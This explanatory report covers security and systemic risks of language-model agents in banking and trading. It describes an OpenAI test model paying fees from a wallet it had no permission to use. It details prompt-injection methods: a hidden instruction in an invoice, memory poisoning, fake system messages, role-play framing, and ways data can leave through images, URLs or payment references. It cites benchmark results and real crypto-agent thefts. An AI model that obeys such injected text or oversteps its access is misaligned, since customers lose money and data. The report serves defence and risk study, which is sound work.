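# Security and systemic risks of language-model agents in retail banking and trading

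## What do language-model agents do in banking, advice and trading?

A language-model agent is a program that connects a language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to tools that act on the outside world. In finance, those tools may read a bank balance, send a payment or place an order for shares. Banks and brokers (firms that carry out trades for customers) have automated such work for decades, mostly with fixed rules written by programmers. In 2026, some began to let agents choose the actions for retail customers (members of the public rather than companies or professional investors).

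An agent with access to money can lose it by misreading an instruction, acting on false news or falling under an outsider's control. Most such failures would hurt one customer or one firm, but central banks also worry about failures that many agents share, which could affect markets, deposits and payments at the same time. The severity of either kind of failure depends a good deal on what the agent can read, what it can do, and who has to approve its actions beforehand.

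### From a message to a completed transfer

A large language model learns patterns of language and fact from huge collections of text. On its own, it can only write new text in response to what it receives. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes an agent as a model with planning, memory and tools added. The agent runs in a loop in which the model chooses a next step, takes it, observes the outcome and continues. The step is usually a tool call, a request by the model that other software carries out.

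Suppose a customer types "move my spare cash to savings" into a banking app. An agent might handle the request like this:

1. The bank's software sends the model the customer's message, the bank's standing instructions and a list of available tools, each with a short description.
2. The model writes a tool call for the balance of the current account. The bank's software checks that the logged-in customer owns the account, looks up the figure and returns it as text: £3,200.
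3. Nothing in the message defines "spare". The model calls another tool, which lists upcoming bills, and finds £1,100 of rent and a £400 card payment due that week. It leaves a further £500 as a cushion and arrives at £1,200.
4. The app shows the proposed transfer, and the customer taps to approve it.
5. The model calls the transfer tool with the account to debit, the account to credit and the amount. The bank's payment software checks the balance and any limits, updates the ledger and returns a reference number.
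6. The model writes a message telling the customer that the money has moved.

The model cannot change the ledger directly. It only produces text, and ordinary software determines whether anything happens as a result, so the bank can enforce firm limits on access and payments whatever the model writes. The choice of £1,200 is harder to control, because the £500 cushion is a guess about what this customer would want, and another run of the same model might leave £200 or £1,000. The agent's final message is also generated text, so proof of the transfer has to come from the ledger. The model receives the list of bills as plain text alongside the customer's request, which makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, where text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

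### Four jobs for an agent

Customers and firms delegate four broad kinds of work to agents. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, though products differ.

| Job | What the agent can read | What it can do | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Customer messages, help pages, account and complaint records | Answer questions, investigate a case, draft a reply | Staff approve decisions such as compensation; routine answers often go out unreviewed |
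| Advice | Balances, spending history, the customer's stated goals, market data | Recommend a budget, a product or a portfolio | The customer, who chooses whether to act |
| Account management and payments | Balances, transactions, upcoming bills | Move savings, set up regular payments, buy with a card | The customer, for each payment or once in advance |
| Trading | Prices, news, the portfolio | Place orders to buy and sell | The customer or a professional trader for each order, or nobody once approvals are off |

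British banks provide examples of the first three. In December 2025 NatWest was testing agents that investigate and analyse complaints, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Lloyds had announced an employee pilot of a tool to help customers manage their money. Starling planned to let customers ask for a personalised budget, and an automated tool would then set up the matching standing orders and spending trackers. Starling's design combines advice and account management in a single conversation, and the two jobs will probably be hard to separate in practice.

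Advice seems the mildest of the four because the agent cannot move money. Its quality still depends on how much information the agent has about the person asking. Martin Dowdall, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, asked in comments to Reuters, "How well do they know the person they're 'talking' to?" PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) cites research showing that 37% of the heaviest AI users rely on AI as their main tool for managing money. These users are unusual, so the figure cannot be applied to the general public.

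Customers may also approve an agent's payments in advance. Lloyds's chief data and analytics officer, Ranil Boteju, told Reuters that an agent could one day invest savings automatically in an ISA, a tax-free British savings account, if the customer had agreed beforehand. The customer would approve a policy and see each transfer only after it had happened. The American broker Robinhood applies a similar idea to shopping. In its launch notice of 27 May 2026, it offered customers a credit card for their agents and gave buying the cheapest available flight as one example (Robinhood, 2026).

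Agents can have the most freedom in trading. When Robinhood (2026) announced a set of agents inside its own app on 29 September, it described an agent that can read the customer's portfolio data and dozens of sources of market data, but can spend only the money in a dedicated account. By default, the customer must approve each trade, but they can turn this requirement off at any time. The company also announced "Loops", standing instructions that an agent will carry out repeatedly, for instance by running a strategy overnight. Customers can buy extra data for their agents, including a service that tracks social-media chatter about thousands of US stocks. With approvals off and a Loop running, an agent could trade on a burst of online gossip without anyone reviewing the gossip or the trade.

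Research systems often divide the trading job among several agents. In the designs that Wang and Saxena examined, analyst agents process market data and news, researcher agents weigh the case for a trade, a manager agent decides, and a trader agent executes the decision. Other systems, which they call alpha miners, search text and figures for signals that may predict prices, then pass them to a separate trading process.

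### The bank's agent and the customer's agent

The same transfer from the same account can pose very different problems for a bank depending on who runs the agent that makes it. A bank's agent is one that the financial firm runs. The firm picks the model, writes its instructions, chooses its tools and can test the whole system before release. A customer's agent is one that another company runs on the customer's behalf. The bank sees only the agent's requests and has to work out from them whether the customer really wanted them.

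A customer's agent can log in with the customer's password and use the app or website as a person would, or it can use a connection that the firm provides for agents. Robinhood built such a connection, which lets customers link outside agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for presenting tools and data to a model. SiliconANGLE's *Robinhood opens its platform to AI agents* (2026) counted the company among the first mainstream consumer finance brands to offer outside agents direct, sanctioned access to a brokerage account and a credit line. Before that, developers had to scrape the app or depend on unofficial connections.

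Agents have arrived at many banks before any such connection. *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorisation. The banks also could not confirm that the actions matched the customers' instructions. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two industry leaders said at a banking conference in June that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. A program logging in and moving money used to be a fair sign of theft, but it may now be the account holder's own assistant.

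Robinhood's in-app agents do not fit neatly into either kind. They are the firm's agents under the definition above, but the firm does not choose what they trade. Robinhood runs the service and sets the outer limits, the customer writes the strategy, and an outside laboratory such as OpenAI supplies the model.

### How agents differ from robo-advisers and trading algorithms

Software was advising savers and trading shares long before language models existed. A typical robo-adviser gives a customer a questionnaire about age, goals and tolerance for losses, converts the answers into a score, and uses the score to choose a ready-made mix of funds. It then buys and sells periodically to keep the mix on target. A conventional trading algorithm might split a large order into small pieces, or sell when a price falls below a set level. Some of these systems use machine learning to make predictions,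 but they work on a narrow set of inputs, mostly numbers, and can take only the kinds of action their designers listed.

An agent can follow instructions written in ordinary language and use ordinary text as evidence. Wang and Saxena argue that this adaptability and grasp of context distinguish financial agents from conventional algorithmic trading. A rule-based savings tool would need an instruction such as "move everything above £1,000 on the first of the month". The agent in the earlier example could act on the phrase "spare cash" and allow for a rent payment that no rule mentioned. In trading, an agent can read a company announcement or news story that a simple price rule would ignore.

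The same flexibility makes an agent harder to check. A tester can run a fixed rule on every awkward case and expect the same answer each time, whereas an agent's input can be any text, and the same input can lead to different actions on different days. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) attributes the slow uptake of advanced AI in important financial decisions partly to the technology's lack of interpretability and predictability. Firms had judged that the potential risks of such uses exceeded the potential gains.

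### How widely firms and customers use them

Generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, code or images, is now common in finance. Agents with real authority over money are much rarer, and readers can easily mistake figures on generative AI for figures on these agents.

In Britain, NatWest, Lloyds and Starling told Reuters in December 2025 that they were working with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, as they prepared for trials of agents with retail customers. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, expected early consumer products to reach the market "in earnest" at the start of 2026. Although these plans were modest, British banks were ahead of their European rivals, partly because the FCA lets firms test new systems under its supervision. In the US, JPMorgan was using agents for back-office work and would not comment on plans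 for customer-facing ones. The research firm Gartner had predicted that 40% of financial services firms would use agents by the end of 2026, and that companies across all industries would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027.

In March 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the stability of the British financial system, found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions, such as whom to lend to or insure, or for core trading and investment. It expected the risks from such systems to grow, possibly fast, because more firms intended to deploy them. The committee asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets, and supported a plan by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to repeat their joint survey of AI use during the year.

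Robinhood opened to customers' agents two months after that meeting, and its figures are the most concrete available for retail trading:

- By 29 September more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic trading accounts, and agents were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day, Robinhood reported.
- By late October the accounts held more than $250 million, out of nearly $400 billion on the whole platform, according to the transcript of the company's earnings call in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

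The first pair of numbers comes to about 200 tool uses per account per day. A tool use can be as minor as looking up a price, so this figure doesn't show how often the agents trade. The amount of money they control is a better measure of their potential effect on a market. The agentic accounts held about 0.06% of the money on the platform, or about $1,700 per account if the number of accounts had not grown since September. Customers have to move money into these accounts deliberately, and most of those who have done so appear to be experimenting with small sums. Growth could still be quick. The company's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said on the call that adoption was accelerating, and customers no longer needed an outside agent to take part.

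Professional firms are more cautious about handing over control. In *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, Lyudvig (2026) reported a survey in which nearly half of capital-markets firms had generative AI in production. Human traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*, that they expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. Traders have a stake in that forecast, but the official view in the same month was similar. According to EconoTimes, Barr (2026) said in a speech on 16 November, *some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, that traders did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading.

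### From one agent's failure to the financial system

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads until the financial system can no longer provide vital services such as payments and credit. If thieves used agents to empty a thousand accounts, the victims might be ruined, but the loss would not be systemic as long as banks kept processing payments and lending. The Bank of England's committee aims for a system that can "absorb rather than amplify shocks", so the thing to look for in any scenario involving agents is whether they would amplify a shock.

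Firms may not guard against the risks of agents well enough on their own. A bank that deploys an agent saves money and time, while part of the harm, such as more payment fraud or markets more prone to sharp moves, falls on others. The Bank of England records the committee's concern that firms' private incentives could fail to take account of such harm. Worry about AI in general is widespread. According to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), 87% of the contacts whom the Federal Reserve surveyed for its November 2026 stability report named AI as a salient risk. But those contacts had in mind cyberattacks, complicated borrowing by AI companies and a possible fall in AI earnings, so the figure is little evidence of worry about agents in particular.

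An agent's failure could reach the wider system by three main routes, of which common behaviour is the most closely tied to trading. According to EconoTimes, Barr was concerned that traders who use a small group of models with overlapping training data could respond to news in similar ways. A shared flaw or one piece of manipulated information would then push many of them in the same direction, even if their agents did not communicate. Commercial choices can further narrow the variety of models in use. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that Robinhood's customers can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. The company made one OpenAI model free until the end of the year, which gives customers a reason to pick the same one.

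Agents could threaten banks by speeding up withdrawals. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it cannot repay all its depositors at once, and a run begins when many try to withdraw together. Agents might detect a better interest rate or a hint of trouble and move deposits automatically, which would leave banks and regulators less time to respond. Reuters reported Barr's warning that even legitimate agents could overwhelm traditional safeguards in this way. The specialists in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) thought such a run unlikely any time soon, because of the technical hurdles and because depositors seldom move their money even when they would earn more by doing so.

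The remaining systemic risk comes from shared suppliers. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, warned that banks and other financial firms get critical services from only a few technology companies, according to EconoTimes. If many banks run their agents on one company's model, an outage at that company can stop all of those agents at once, even if none of them has made a bad decision.

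## How can an outsider take over an agent with access to an account?

An attacker can redirect a customer's money while the agent keeps running. Thieves have usually needed the customer's password or had to persuade the customer to pay them. An agent already has permission to use the account, so a thief may only need to get it to read text that makes it send them the money.

An outsider can take over an agent through prompt injection, a risk that developers have reduced but not eliminated. In tests published in 2026, attacks succeeded from under 1% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, the channel that carried the injected text and how persistently the attacker tried. Several agents controlling cryptocurrency have lost real money, though not always through injection.

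### Why a model confuses data with instructions

As in the savings example, the model receives its instructions, the customer's request and any tool results as one long sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, but the model has no separate channel for commands. It generates its next words from the whole sequence, so a sentence in an email can affect its output just as a sentence from the customer can.

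Most banking software avoids this problem because a programmer decided in advance which fields can trigger a payment, whereas a language model has no such list of fields. If someone types "send £500 to Alice" in the reference field of a payment, the banking software stores the words and prints them on a statement.

Developers can train a model to favour instructions from the trusted parts of the text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, concludes that this training reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, and that better-written instructions will not remove the weakness because it lies in the architecture. Developers also cannot train the model to ignore everything it reads, because an agent that pays bills has to act on the amount and due date in an invoice. Attackers exploit this need to let text influence the agent's actions.

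### An invoice with a hidden instruction

Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a builder's emailed invoice for £240. The agent can read messages, open attachments, add payees and send payments. An attacker has broken into the builder's mailbox and altered the invoice. It looks normal on screen, with the builder's name and usual account number, but it also contains a fake notice from the bank, in white type on a white background, that gives a different account for payments to this builder.

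The agent opens the attachment with a tool that returns the invoice as plain text. The conversion removes the colours, so the hidden line looks like every other line. If the model treats that line as a genuine notice, the agent adds the attacker's account as a payee and calls the payment tool. The bank's payment software confirms that the customer is logged in, the account holds enough money and the amount is under the limit, so it sends the £240. The agent then reports that it has paid the builder. The customer may not find out that this is false until the builder asks for the money.

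The attacker did not need the customer's password or any contact with the agent. Fraudsters have long sent people invoices with altered account details, and careful people sometimes pay them. In this attack, however, a customer who opened the invoice to check it would see nothing wrong. If an approval screen showed the new account number, the customer could still stop the payment by comparing that number with the one on the invoice.

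### Direct attacks, misused tools and poisoned memory

The invoice is a case of indirect injection, because the hostile text reaches the model through something the agent reads. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that the attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent, and only has to place text in a web page, email, document or database record that the agent will consult. One poisoned web page can also affect many agents. *AgentCanary* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, treats this repeated triggering as the core threat, more than the chance that the attack succeeds on any single reading.

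In direct injection, the attacker writes to the agent. A bank's customer-service agent must accept messages from anyone with an account, including a fraudster who pretends to be a colleague or claims a manager has already approved a refund. Researchers often test such attacks together with jailbreaks, in which users try to bypass a model's safety training.

Both kinds of injection move money by misusing tools the agent already has. Adding a payee, raising a transfer limit and sending a payment are all routine steps, but together they can empty an account. Some agents can also do more than their list of tools suggests. Wang and Saxena checked the published code of seven research designs for trading agents and found that two of them run model-written programs directly on the host computer, without isolation. An attacker who controlled such a model might reach files and passwords as well as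 the trading account.

Memory poisoning works more slowly. Many agents keep notes between conversations, such as a customer's usual payees, and feed them back to the model later. An attacker could plant a false note, for example a wrong account number for the landlord. When the customer asks the agent to pay the rent weeks afterwards, nothing in that conversation looks suspicious, and deleting the email that planted the note no longer helps. According to the security vendor PointGuard AI, in *ElizaOS AI Agent Tricked Into Sending 55 ETH*, researchers demonstrated the technique in mid-2025 on agents built with the ElizaOS framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that it appeared again in July 2026, when four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days.

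### FinVault: attacks on agents doing financial work

Most tests of injection use general office tasks, but *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, January 2026) uses financial ones. It has 31 sandboxes, which are isolated copies of financial workflows, based on real regulatory cases in lending, insurance, securities, payments, money-laundering checks and risk management. Each sandbox has permission checks, an audit log and a database that the agent can change.

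The sandboxes contain 107 weaknesses, such as a way to approve a loan above the limit or to see another customer's records. Financial compliance staff and security researchers wrote a first set of attacks, a language model produced variations, and security experts checked the results. Each weakness has eight types of attack and one harmless request, for a total of 856 attacks and 963 test cases. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it met a condition set in advance, such as the approved loan exceeding the limit.

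In one sandbox, the agent acts as a compliance officer who reviews international transfers. One of its tools splits a large transfer into smaller ones, which could keep each payment below the threshold for reporting to the authorities. An attacker passed off such a split as a software test, and the agent carried it out. In a lending sandbox, the agent refused when an attacker posing as a colleague asked for final approval of a 1.5 million yuan loan to someone who earned 15,000 yuan a month.

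The table gives results for the ten models without any added defence. The last column shows the share of the 107 weaknesses that at least one of the eight attacks exploited.

| Model | Developer | Attacks that succeeded | Weaknesses exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 50.0% | 86% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | ByteDance | 42.3% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 37.6% | 71% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 35.6% | 77% |
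| GPT-5-Mini | OpenAI | 27.1% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 23.6% | 55% |
| Gemini-Flash-Preview | Google | 23.6% | 53% |
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu | 16.5% | 41% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | Anthropic | 7.4% | 21% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | Anthropic | 6.7% | 26% |

The last column is more worrying for a bank because a thief needs only one method that works. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the largest share of attacks, but an attacker with all eight methods could exploit 28 of the 107 weaknesses. Yang and colleagues attribute the Claude models' low rates partly to caution, since they tended to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous.

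The most successful attacks gave the agent a fictional role, with an average success rate of 33% across the ten models, faked a system message that overrode its instructions (31%) or presented the request as hypothetical (31%). Appeals to urgency or sympathy worked 28% of the time, and impersonating someone in authority worked 25% of the time. The other methods were slipping false tool commands into a request (23%), escalating gradually over several messages (23%) and disguising the request in a computer encoding (21%). Four of the five most successful methods depend on a plausible story, much like fraud against human staff.

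Yang and colleagues also found insurance work easier to attack than lending on most models, and suggest that insurers' discretion over exceptions gives fraudsters more to exploit. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weak because the paper's full list of sandboxes puts a review of insurance claims under credit and a review of supply-chain credit under insurance.

The defences were three guard models, which read a conversation and flag suspected attacks. They made a lot of trouble for honest customers:

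- Meta's LLaMA Guard 4 caught 61% of the attacks and flagged 32 of the 107 harmless requests.
- The older LLaMA Guard 3 caught 37% of the attacks and flagged 47 harmless requests, or 44%, so it was more likely to flag an honest request than a hostile one.
- OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged only 13 harmless requests, but it missed 78% of the attacks.

If one request in a thousand were hostile, even LLaMA Guard 4 would raise about 490 false alarms for each attack it caught. A detector built for finance may do better. Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Conversations Risk Detection LLMs in Financial Agents via Multi-Stage Generative Rollout*, reported that theirs scored 90% on a measure that combines the share of unsafe conversations found with the share of alarms that were correct. They developed it with recorded conversations from a collection other than FinVault, so the score is weak evidence of how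 it would perform on FinVault.

FinVault mostly measures what a dishonest user can do to a firm's own agent, because its attacks arrive as requests. It provides less evidence on attacks through text hidden in invoices and web pages. The models it tested are also about a year old or older, and the best evidence on newer models comes from tests outside banking.

### How often indirect injection works on newer models

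In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested indirect injection on a working system in May 2026. They installed OpenClaw, an agent program that can run a user's email, files and chats, and connected it to live test accounts and a real cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. Their 169 attacks used seven channels and had five goals, including sending money from the wallet. They checked the outgoing emails and transaction records to see whether the attacks worked.

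The attacks' overall success rate ranged from 10.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at 27.2%. Success rates varied far more by channel than by model. All 15 attacks sent through group chats worked on every model, because OpenClaw passed on messages from anyone in the group as if the user had written them. Hostile emails worked in 2% to 20% of cases. Group chats accounted for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, so fixing this flaw in OpenClaw would probably remove most of that model's measured risk.

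Zhao and colleagues then added a filter for incoming text and a set of fixed rules that checked each tool call before it ran. With both in place, none of the attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded, and the rules interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls during ordinary work. The result is encouraging for banks, which already check payments outside the model, but the researchers wrote the rules with these attacks in mind and tested them against the same attacks.

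In October, a larger test, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), gave 19 models long computing tasks and hid attacks in the files, settings and program output that they would come across. Attacks on undefended agents succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% for the most resistant model to 41.9% for the least. Models with higher scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning were only slightly harder to hijack, so a bank can't assume that a cleverer model is safer. On a set of especially vulnerable cases, warnings in the agent's instructions cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while guard models cut it only to about 44%.

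These success rates also affect whether an attack spreads from one agent to others. Wang and Saxena use LivePI's figures to consider a compromised agent that posts hostile text where ten other agents will read it. Even with the most resistant model, which had a 10.7% attack success rate, the text would compromise 1.07 other agents on average, just enough for an outbreak to grow. The result depends heavily on the channel. At the 2% rate for Claude Opus 4.6 over email, the text would have to reach more than 50 agents for an outbreak to grow.

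### Why persistent attackers do better than fixed tests

A fixed test runs a prepared set of attacks on each model and counts the successes, but real attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An adaptive attacker can improve these odds by studying each failure and changing the next attempt.

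By autumn 2026, the older tests had become too easy to be of much use. Attacks saved from a public contest between human attackers worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) then showed that such low rates guaranteed little protection against attackers that adapt. The Google DeepMind team assigned 16 attacking agents to each of 100 scenarios. The agents could share notes and had up to 320 attempts between them per scenario. To succeed, they had to make the target call a tool unrelated to its task, with the right details filled in.

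The strongest attacker tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, eventually hijacked another copy of Argon in 34% of the scenarios. It hijacked three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in 99%. The attacker's ability made a large difference. Within 150 attempts, Argon hijacked its copy in 13% of the scenarios, while attackers built on three weaker Gemini models never did. If that pattern holds, a bank's agent could become easier to hijack just because thieves get better models, even if the bank changes nothing.

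A bank would probably face lower rates than these. The tool calls in the experiment were harmless in themselves, such as logging a blood-pressure reading, so the target model could not block the attack by detecting a theft. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models. In a smaller comparison with those protections on, an older target and a weaker attacker, the attack worked in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

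A thief may not get hundreds of attempts at one customer's agent before somebody notices, but can practise on another agent first. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) used one model to write and revise emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The assistant's user had not authorised it to send anything. It sent a message in 0.67% of cases in response to the original emails and in 96.7% in response to the revised ones. Without further changes, the best of the revised emails worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. The attacking model had seen the assistant's standing instructions, which a real thief might have to guess.

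### Can anyone rule injection out?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. Their argument mainly concerns false claims rather than hidden commands. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. A filter that searches for hidden instructions may find none, but the request is dangerous if the approval is false. The researchers tested two of Meta's injection detectors on pairs of emails that differed only in such a claim, and the detectors did little better than guessing, or worse.

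The proof compares two situations that the agent cannot tell apart, even after every available check. In one, the department head approved the refund, and the agent should pay. In the other, an attacker invented the approval. The agent must therefore pay with the same probability, *p*, in both, so it pays the attacker with probability *p* and refuses the legitimate refund with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so making the agent stricter reduces fraudulent payments only by increasing wrongful refusals.

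The proof's weak point is that it assumes the two situations look identical. It doesn't establish that such pairs will always exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that a digital signature, a check against records or a question to the user can tell some of them apart. They reply that attackers can invent an endless variety of claims, while each check covers only some of them. But the same reasoning applies to a human clerk handed a perfectly forged letter, and banks have long coped with that problem by telephoning customers, delaying unusual payments and capping losses.

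Payments are relatively easy to protect because a bank can confirm the payee, the amount and the customer's consent without relying on the model. Clear limits on the agent also help. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, GPT-5.4 sent unauthorised messages to outsiders in 34% of scenarios when its instructions didn't say whether it could, and in none when the user had said that such messages needed approval. For the older GPT-5.2, the rate fell from 65% to 12%. Kurakin and colleagues also recommend several layers of defence rather than relying on the model's training alone.

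These protections make an agent less convenient, because the customer has to do part of the work whenever the agent asks a question. They also help less in trading, where an agent often has to act on claims, such as those in a news report, that its user can't confirm either.

### Thefts, attempts and demonstrations

The clearest theft by injection took place in May 2026 and involved two AI systems. Grok is a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. Bankr is a cryptocurrency service whose bot, Bankrbot, can act on posts there. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for each X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker first used a digital membership pass in Grok's wallet to expand what the wallet could transfer. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code, which Grok translated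 and relayed to Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated Grok's public reply as an order and sent away 3 billion tokens of a currency called DRB.

The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* describes the attack only as reported. According to Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*, the attacker deleted the message before anyone could save its exact text.

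An ordinary software rule blocking replies from Grok could have prevented the loss. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had such a block to guard against this kind of attack, but Bankr lost it when rewriting the software. Bankr has since added a stricter block. The attacker offered to return 80% of the tokens, though DRB's supporters say he did so only after they had obtained his personal details.

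Other losses fit the label of injection less well:

- In March 2025 an intruder got into the control panel of AIXBT, a bot that comments on crypto markets, and used it to send away about $100,000, according to the OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025). This was a conventional break-in, although the intruder then gave the agent its orders in words.
- In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent tokens worth about $250,000 to a stranger who had asked for a small sum for a sick uncle, as *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, a post on a site for programmers, recounts. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, cautions that the transfer may have been a publicity stunt.
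- In April 2026 University of California researchers reported malicious versions of the services that pass messages between agents and models. The OECD's *Malicious AI Routers Enable Cryptocurrency and Credential Theft* (2026) records that these services inserted harmful code and stole passwords and cryptocurrency. A perfectly resistant model would not have helped, because the attacker sat between the model and the agent.

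All of these losses were in cryptocurrency, and none came from an ordinary bank or brokerage account. Crypto is an easier target because a completed transfer is hard to reverse and some agents take orders from public posts. The record is also small and incomplete, and laboratory results can easily be mistaken for real thefts. For instance, PointGuard AI's headline about ElizaOS described a research demonstration as a theft of 55 ether. AIXBT lost that amount, so PointGuard AI probably confused the two cases.

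An agent can also misuse a wallet without an attacker. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI research model testing a crypto trading app paid its fees from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value. Limiting which wallets the agent could open would have prevented this, but a filter for hostile text would not, because there was no such text to block.

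Criminals have started to set traps for agents that browse and pay. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for this purpose. Evidence of attempts and preparation is weaker than evidence of losses, but the method is the same as in the invoice example and would work the same way on an agent with a bank account.

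## How can an agent expose customers' financial data?

An agent that cannot move money may still pass customers' balances, payments, names and addresses to someone who should not have them. An attacker can cause this with the same kind of injected text that redirects a payment. Agents can also expose data without an attacker, through faulty software, careless record-keeping or a connection that gives them more access than they need.

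In 2026, two security companies found serious flaws in assistants that bank customers were already using. The banks fixed the flaws, and neither company reported that anyone had used them to steal customers' data. The clearest exposure of real customers' records that year happened when a bank employee uploaded them to an unapproved AI app.

### What an attacker needs

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argued that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these properties blocks the theft. According to the AI Agent Knowledge Base, researchers at Meta developed the idea into an "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent should have at most two of the properties in one session.

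A banking assistant will struggle to follow that rule. It needs private data to be useful, and anyone who knows a customer's account number can send a small payment with hostile text in the reference field. The route through which data could leave is probably the easiest part for a bank to control. Willison found that when researchers reported such flaws in well-known assistants, the suppliers usually responded by closing that route.

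Customers who assemble their own agents get less protection. A read-only connection to a bank account cannot send data out, but adding an email tool exposes the agent to hostile text and gives it a way to send account data to others. The bank and the email company may both be unaware that the customer has combined the two tools.

### How a transaction history could leave

Suppose a customer asks an agent to summarise three months of spending. The agent loads the transactions, and one payment reference contains an instruction to pass the list on. If the model obeys, the route depends on what the agent and the customer's app can do:

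- With an email tool, the agent can send the list straight to the attacker. A copy may remain in the sent folder, where the customer could find it.
- An agent that can open web pages can add the data to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. The server records the address, so the attacker gets the data even if no such page exists.
- An agent with neither tool may still be able to put an image in its answer. The customer's app fetches the image from the attacker's server in order to display it, and the image's address carries the data.
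- A link can carry data in the same way, but the customer has to click it.
- An agent that can make payments could send the attacker one cent with data in the reference field. Euro transfers allow only 140 characters there, according to Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026), which is enough for a few balances but not for three months of spending.

In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fictitious banking agent could be tricked into leaking customer data by email. While working on a customer's request, the agent read a message telling it to send some of the customer's details to an outside address. Across 16 banking tasks, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time on most of the six models. Across a broader set of 48 tasks, it succeeded about 15% of the time on average, and none of the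 standard defences stopped every leak.

The models guarded passwords much better than other details. When the message asked only for a password, five of the six models never sent it. When it asked for the account balance and address, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 93% of cases. A password is obviously secret, but a banking agent routinely tells its user balances and addresses, so a request for them looks normal. These models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

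### Flaws in live bank assistants

The security company Blue41 tested an assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026, *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*). The testers sent €0.02 to an account and put instructions for the assistant in the payment description. When the account holder asked for recent transactions, the assistant displayed a fake request from the bank to confirm the customer's identity again.

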